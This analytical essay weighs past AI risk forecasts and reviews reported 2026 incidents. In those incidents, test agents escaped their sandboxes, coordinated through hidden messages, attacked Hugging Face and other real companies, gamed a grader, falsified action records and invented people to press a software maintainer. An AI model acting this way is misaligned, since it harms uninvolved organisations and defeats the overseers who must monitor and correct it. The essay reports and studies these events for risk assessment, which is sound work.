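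Accounts of the prediction could easily omit both the condition and the distinction. The excerpt in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* does not mention guardrails. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years," which is only the early end of his range.

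The range ended in July 2026, and no large biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known. Amodei was describing what AI would be able to do without safeguards, so the lack of a known attack doesn't refute him. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models might become able that year to guide an unskilled person through work that normally takes a doctorate in virology. The evidence on that ability is mixed. OpenAI raised its danger rating for biological weapons that year and its o3 model passed the virology test, but novices in the laboratory trial did no better with mid-2025 models than without them.

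AI appears to have acquired much of the knowledge on time, but the practical ability remained unproven with the models in that trial. The prediction can't be scored more exactly because "substantial risk" has no number attached. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two." That margin is nearly as long as the whole period in his testimony, though it would be impressive over a decade.

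Matt Clifford, an adviser to then British prime minister Rishi Sunak, gave a similar warning on TalkTV in June 2023. The National (2023) quotes him as saying that the models he expected in two years' time could pose threats that "could kill many humans, not all humans." He was warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons if governments did not start thinking about regulation and safety.

Verdict turned this into a warning that society might have just two years to save the world. In the same interview, Clifford had called two years the "bullish end of the spectrum" for AI overtaking human intelligence. He later said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). Clifford had not predicted a mass killing by AI, and none had occurred when his two years ended in June 2025. His actual claim is too vague to score because he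 never specified how many deaths "many" meant or how to tell whether a model could cause them.

Even careful graders can confuse a prediction about what AI will be able to do with a prediction about what will happen. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that capabilities able to cause "a very serious incident," with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, would arrive that year. The LessWrong user jessicata, who grades AI predictions annually, marked this "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had come true. The prediction could still be correct without such an incident, because a dangerous capability can exist for some time before anyone misuses it.

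### Predictions that were too cautious

Most of the predictions for 2025 that jessicata graded had overestimated AI. She points out that people who expect fast progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. But one of her own predictions was too pessimistic about AI's abilities. In 2023 she gave AI a small puzzle about repeated words and predicted that in 2025 it would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked this prediction wrong, having underestimated the progress of reasoning models.

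The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and the boom accelerated. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too early, but since 2023 he has thought that AI will become smarter than people sooner than he once estimated.

Surveys are a fairer sample, because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. By his count, the respondents had expected about nine by early 2023, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50 percent every time. Multiplying or dividing all the forecast times by 1.5 would have worsened the score, which fits Alexander's finding of as many early misses as late ones.

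AI advanced faster in writing and coding than the respondents expected, and more slowly in robotics and games. They were again far too cautious about mathematics. The median respondent didn't give AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, until 2051, but AI could almost certainly win it already.

### What studies of old forecasts found

The most cited study of AI predictions contains an error in its best-known result. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human thinking. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. About a third of the expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, no matter when the expert was writing. The data did not support a popular theory that experts predict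 AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later found that the comparison with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each prediction had been made, not who had made it, so some people counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by group, 54 percent of those from researchers working on artificial general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those from other AI researchers. The corrected data still showed a preference for that range, but no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference.

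Published predictions probably lean early. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. The predictions also come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of those in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

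Armstrong and Sotala's most useful idea may be their distinction between "grind" and "insight." People are fairly good at estimating how long known work will take with enough money and staff (grind), but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea (insight). A date for advanced AI is therefore more credible if the forecaster can show that no new idea is needed, which few of the forecasters in their collection tried to do.

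### Why survival is weak evidence

People have warned about AI for decades, and humanity is still here. That is only slight evidence against their warnings, unless they claimed to be nearly certain.

Suppose one view puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent per decade and another puts it at 0.1 percent, and that a reader finds them equally credible. The first gives a safe decade a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.999. After one safe decade, the credibility of the first view is

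(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.474

The probability of the first view has dropped from 50 percent to about 47. After five decades without a catastrophe it would still be 37 percent, and it would take about 210 years to fall to 10 percent. If the first view were correct, humanity would have had only about a one-in-nine chance of surviving that long.

The calculation assumes the risk is the same in every decade. Most people who warn about AI expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than today's, so the calculation overstates how informative survival is.

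A confident prediction of doom is much easier to test. If the first view had given a 99 percent chance of catastrophe within the decade, one safe decade would cut its credibility from 50 percent to 1 percent. A forecaster who had claimed complete certainty would be wrong. None of the forecasts of harm above came close to certainty, and the dates in most of the numerical warnings from named experts have not yet passed.

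Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure." His prediction will have failed if no such AI exists by the end of 2026.

### Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

Amodei and Clifford both hoped the harm they warned of would not happen. If a warning persuades companies to add safeguards and no attack follows, the warning will look like a false alarm even though it may have worked.

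The more effective the precautions against an attack, the less anyone can learn from its absence. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of an attack without safeguards, a skeptic sees a 1 percent chance, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. If nobody adds safeguards and no attack happens, the forecaster's chance of being right falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent. If safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk, the two predictions become 5 percent and 0.25 percent, and the absence of an attack lowers the forecaster's chance of being right only to about 49 percent.

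Anyone whose prediction fails can use this excuse, so it should count only if the speaker stated the condition beforehand and people then took precautions that could plausibly have prevented the harm. Amodei stated the condition in his written testimony. He partly meets the second requirement, because Anthropic and other companies added safeguards, though nobody has shown that these stopped an attack. Hinton's radiology forecast meets neither requirement, because he attached no condition and hospitals went on training radiologists.

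Researchers can test a conditional warning without waiting for a disaster by removing a model's safeguards in a controlled setting and measuring how much the model helps with an attack. The warning was premature if the model provides little help, whatever precautions companies took. If it helps a great deal, the lack of an attack so far offers little reassurance.

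## Incidents and tests of dangerous abilities

Removing a model's safeguards is a good way to measure what it could do, as long as the test is properly controlled. Several tests in 2026 were not, and AI agents broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with them. Tests measure what AI can do under chosen conditions, while real incidents show actual harm, though AI's part in them is often unclear. Both can be judged against the threshold in California's SB 53 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

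### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the agents had hopeless tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

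METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within four hours the agents could produce the right answer to any task by cheating. They carried on for days because they expected the grader to check how they had got the answer, although OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions.

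Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

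The breach was the kind of event SB 53 describes, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The damage was small largely because of what the agents were trying to do.

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

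It had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the affected system, but did not understand what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had found other ways onto the internet. I find this more worrying than the break-in because people had already tried to fix the problem.

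METR's assessment is the best outside evidence about the agents' behavior, but it was brief. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable." OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the inquiry left out, including the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. For information on those, the public depends on the two companies and the security firms they brought in.

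Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is less likely in OpenAI's case, because the victim had announced the attack before OpenAI disclosed it.

### Intrusions in other laboratories' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found. In one, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, and used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an experimental model broke into a company and stopped when it recognized that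 the target was real.

A fourth case, from January, turned up only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The two victims it had reached by late July had not noticed anything.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google says that the model stopped each time it recognized a real company and that the episode did not warrant disclosure. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that the episode became public in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed an intrusion by one of its models in August and promised a full account. Most of these cases surfaced only when somebody went looking, so the known total is a minimum.

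Much of this list, though, is the same kind of mistake repeated. The same testing firm, Irregular, took part in the Anthropic, Google and Meta tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors that left internet access open, and Google's had a similar cause. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* includes OpenAI among the companies whose models escaped through Irregular's flaws, but the Hugging Face attack started on OpenAI's own systems, where the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw.

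The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access open during a hacking exercise that AI agents attempted 122 times. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3 percent). These rates apply to a hard exercise with safeguards switched off, not to ordinary use.

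In the worst of these runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

### Attacks by people using AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

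The Japanese figures count breaches whether or not the attackers used AI. Investigators think many of them did, but part of the increase could have other causes, such as more diligent reporting. SB 53 would also not add these breaches together. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. One successful attack on such infrastructure could do much more damage than hundreds of ordinary breaches.

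AI companies can see some misuse directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and attempted biological misuse. But a company can report only the misuse it detects on its own models. The British agency found that attackers were also using cheap open models, which nobody monitors in this way.

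### Did AI cause the Binance theft?

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The loss was more than six times SB 53's threshold, so whether the theft qualifies under the law depends on what part AI played. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

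An earlier theft supports him. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). They did it by compromising a software developer's laptop and stealing the developer's credentials, Fortune (2026) reports. The same group could evidently steal more than $1 billion without hijacking an AI tool, and it might have robbed Binance by another route.

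AI may still have contributed. Suppose the thieves had a 50 percent chance of success without the AI tool and a 60 percent chance with it. The tool would then account for one-sixth of their chance of success, and one-sixth of $6.3 billion is $1.05 billion. With these hypothetical percentages, even a modest advantage would account for a loss above the threshold.

SB 53 does not divide losses in this way, and it also requires the model to have contributed in one of the ways the law lists. People planned and directed this theft, so it was probably not an attack without meaningful human oversight. A hijacked tool has in some sense escaped its user's control, but here thieves took control of it. I think the theft was large enough to be a catastrophe, and AI was one of several means used to carry it out. It is poor evidence for warnings about AI acting on its own, and somewhat better evidence that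 companies are giving AI tools access that is valuable to thieves.

Hackers stole almost $600 million in total in two smaller thefts in April. The forensics firm TRM Labs inferred from the thefts' sophistication that the hackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026).

| Event in 2026 | Known harm | AI's part | Against the SB 53 threshold |
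|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Limited data taken; no injuries | Agents attacked without human direction | Right kind of event, far too small |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta intrusions | Some data taken; no injuries reported | Agents attacked without human direction | Right kind, far too small |
| AISI's test | None found | Agents' most serious attempts failed | Right kind, no harm |
| Autumn's rise in attacks | Many separate breaches | People used AI; its share is unclear | Breaches do not add up |
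| April cryptocurrency thefts | Almost $600 million in total | Inferred | Too small |
| Binance theft | About $6.3 billion | One of several means | Large enough, probably the wrong kind |

### Tests of hacking ability

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through in many steps. In May a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the result shows that the model can complete the second range but not how reliably.

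Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them.

Part of the *International AI Safety Report* is now out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who published it in February, found that AI could help attackers at many stages but could not reliably carry out a long, multi-stage attack without people stepping in. Five months later, OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack on Hugging Face. The breach doesn't show that a lone criminal with a public model could do the same, because there were many agents with a lot of computing power, and the company noticed them within days. But it is stronger evidence of ability than a test on a simulated network, because Hugging Face had real defenses and staff.

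### Tests of help with biological weapons

The best evidence on biology comes from the laboratory trial whose results most forecasters failed to predict. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that represent stages of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

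The trial had only nine successes, too few to settle much. The success rates of the two groups differed by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from about nine points worse with AI to six points better. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists.

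A trial of written planning gave a different result. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model without safeguards scored an average of 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the difference between the two trials makes sense, because a model can supply knowledge in writing, while much of laboratory work is manual skill that a beginner has to practice.

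No known biological attack with AI's help comes close to SB 53's threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not establish that the danger exists. The laboratory trial is more than a year old, and repeating it with the models of late 2026 would be more useful than further argument about the original results.

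### Engineering failure or loss of control

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said of the Hugging Face breach, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" (The Korea Times, *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models*, 2026). On this reading, developers told agents to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks and failed to secure the test environments. Anthropic likewise believes that its own incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been isolated as intended.

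Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, in the same article, called the breach the most autonomous hacking by a language model yet seen. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot," and Christiano treats it as evidence that the takeover risk is more than theoretical. People on both sides can agree about what went wrong in July but disagree about whether better test environments would solve the problem or only postpone it until a more capable system escaped from a good one.

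The breach only loosely fits the definition of loss of control. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day of its alert. For the 11 days before that, it could not correct the agents because it did not know what they were doing. This was more a failure of monitoring than evidence that the agents could resist.

The agents' goals also fit the engineering interpretation fairly well. Claude kept to its assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. At OpenAI, METR found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. All were small trials aimed at the grader, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, some of these agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might be useful to the group, which is closer to what people who fear a takeover expect.

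If the agents attacked only because a badly built test confused them, clearer evidence that a target was real should make them stop. Anthropic tested this by restarting its models partway through the incidents and editing what they saw. Clues that the attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 mostly continued as the evidence of a real target grew, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The experimental model that had stopped by itself in the original incident kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

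In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had withdrawn that judgment and attributed them partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased toward finishing the task. AISI's results also make impossible tasks a weaker excuse, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

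In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how far the improvement carries over to real targets.

A more decisive test would give agents solvable tasks, explicit limits and a clear order to stop, in an environment that gives them a way to disobey. If the engineering reading is right, violations should almost disappear. If agents keep working around the order or hide what they are doing, better isolation alone is not the answer. The test would have to be large. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent gives

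p ≈ 3 / n

A series of 300 test runs without a violation would show only that the violation rate is probably below 1 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at a rate of 1 percent, 20,000 agents would commit about 200 violations. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, and even then two agents in a batch of 20,000 could disobey.

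Test runs without incident would be weaker evidence of safety if the models could tell they were being tested, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that models were getting better at telling. Evidence from ordinary work is therefore more informative. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during both internal use and evaluations, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The effects were minimal. Faulty hacking tests cannot explain all of these cases, since some occurred during internal use.

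## How critics, politicians and the public have responded

### Jet engines and second chances

Yann LeCun, who blames the incidents of 2026 on engineering failures, has for years argued that AI will become safe the way jet engines did. Engineers built crude turbojets, studied what broke and improved them, without first proving that they would be safe. He also argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a machine would need to outwit people. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* names Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as others who doubt that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent.

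The advances of 2026 do not refute LeCun's point about the physical world, since hacking and mathematics require little knowledge of it. But the disaster Amodei describes, in which agents take over the internet, would also require little knowledge of the physical world.

Jensen Huang sees safety mainly as an engineering matter. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he wants companies to put more engineers on it and governments to enforce existing laws before writing new ones. The history of the jet engine gives little support for leaving safety to the companies, because regulators certify an engine design before airlines can carry passengers with it, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. The equivalent for AI would be testing before release and public incident reports, which are much of what people calling for regulation want.

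Hinton answers that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian in October, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. So far people have been able to make repairs after every failure, though OpenAI's first repair in July kept its agents off the internet for only about four days. LeCun's approach works if AI keeps failing in small ways before it can fail in a large one, but nobody has shown that it will.

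### Numbers without a method

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to count similar events in the past. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones hit, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers technology and governments, so forecasters rely on personal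 judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less.

A good track record would normally help to decide whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show why it can't here. One always reports the true probability of an event. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. Her average Brier score is worse by

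0.01 × (0.01² / 3) ≈ 0.0000003

where 0.01²/3 is the average squared error on the events she gets wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the difference. They assume that each forecaster gets different questions, which leaves a great deal to luck. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 might be enough. The 2022 tournament had far fewer, so the objection holds either way.

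Critics also suspect the estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some forecasting contests use a scoring rule with an infinite penalty for assigning a 0 percent chance to something that then happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to give a higher number.

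Their conclusion is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough. They want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject limits on AI development because they think such limits would probably increase the risk.

Their own objection also applies to that last claim, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. No record of past cases or theory shows that restrictions would make extinction more likely. Skeptics can't get a reliable low estimate from experience either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

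Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of AI progress but object to forecasts of extinction, because those can never be scored.

*Big bang, low bar*, a response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, makes a case that doesn't depend on a precise probability. It applies the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, critics have to show that the risk is negligible, which is as hard as showing that it is 10 percent when there is no method for estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if extinction counts as an almost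 unlimited loss, even a minuscule chance of it outweighs everything else a government does. The principle justifies studying the risk and taking modest precautions, but a long halt to AI development needs some evidence that the risk is more than minuscule.

### Huang against Hinton

On 20 September 2026, Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Three days later, on Ezra Klein's podcast, he attacked Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Huang also argued that such predictions are harmful because young people who expect AI to take every job may not bother with college.

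Huang also brought up Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists. According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), he argued that reading scans is a task, while a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose and care for patients, so automating the task allowed hospitals to treat more people and increased their need for doctors. This is a good argument about jobs, but it has no bearing on whether people can control an AI system more capable than they are.

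Hinton had already conceded that his numbers were not scientific. In August he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess." In September he told the BBC that nobody knew how to estimate the risk sensibly, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume it was as low as 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. In October he told the Guardian that people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that he gave the numbers so they would take the danger of AI as seriously.

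Hinton's bus comparison depends more on the probability of a crash than he suggests, because people board buses every day knowing that a few crash. It also leaves out the downsides of not boarding, which for AI include lost medical advances and the chance that a rival develops the technology instead. But Huang's estimate of zero is no more scientific than Hinton's 10 percent.

Huang's estimate of zero risk was for 2030, while Hinton's 2024 estimate covered thirty years. Spread evenly over that period, Hinton's estimate gives a risk of between 1.4 and 2.9 percent over the next four years. Klein had described Hinton's figure as the chance of "societal collapse," but it was for extinction.

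### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots." They answered the pause letter on 31 March 2023 in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) objected that the letter's signers worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring harm that companies were already doing. The statement lists the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The four also argued that describing AI as a mind hides who is responsible, since "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

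They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to be accountable for what their products generate. The pause letter's signers had also asked for liability, so the two groups wanted some of the same laws, though for different reasons. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as partly about identity, between people who had come to see themselves as rival camps.

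Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's other harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated various outcomes.

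The extinction headlines worked as intended. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | AI's ability to cause immediate harms | Their likelihood | Their impact |
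|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) | Not measured | Not measured |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured | +0.36 (1 to 10) | −0.42 (1 to 10) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 (1 to 5) | +0.07 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

Only the February increase remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance. Only the drop of 0.42 in May fits the distraction theory, and it narrowly missed significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce that drop, and its margin of error rules out one of more than about 0.2 points. Every group in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

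Hoes was not hoping this result would make people who warn about extinction look good. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the paper, in which she called their concern "sci-fi doom."

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Gebru and her co-authors were also worried about journalists, lawmakers and research funds, whose time and money are limited, and the experiments can't show whether that worry is justified. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, but the states now suing OpenAI complain about both harm to children and rogue agents in the same lawsuits, so at least some officials are addressing both kinds of problem.

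### Who gains from the warnings?

David Sacks has pressed the charge of regulatory capture harder than anyone. He is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In May 2025 he said that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry but that companies had exaggerated it far beyond the evidence, and added, "The question is why?" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). That October he accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups.

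The mechanism he describes is real. A safety law that cost every company $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million, but only about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's, which had reached an annualized $44 billion by May 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #167*. A large company could welcome such a law because it would ruin smaller ones.

Anthropic's record only partly supports Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said after the bill became law that it could accept it. But SB 53's revenue threshold means that it burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals and spares nearly all start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks that such thresholds protect small firms and that the company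 would have preferred a single federal standard.

Hinton distrusts the companies for the opposite reason. "If you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it," he says in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. The history of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act supports his view more than Sacks's, since California and New York both ended up with weaker rules than legislators first proposed.

Sacks made his best argument on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they should slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that they had business reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could bring enormous product-liability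 claims and because customers want predictable software.

Sacks was right that the companies could do more by themselves, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model. But he told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, and in the same post dismissed their request for an antitrust waiver as a pretext for a cartel. Antitrust law might forbid the two leading competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

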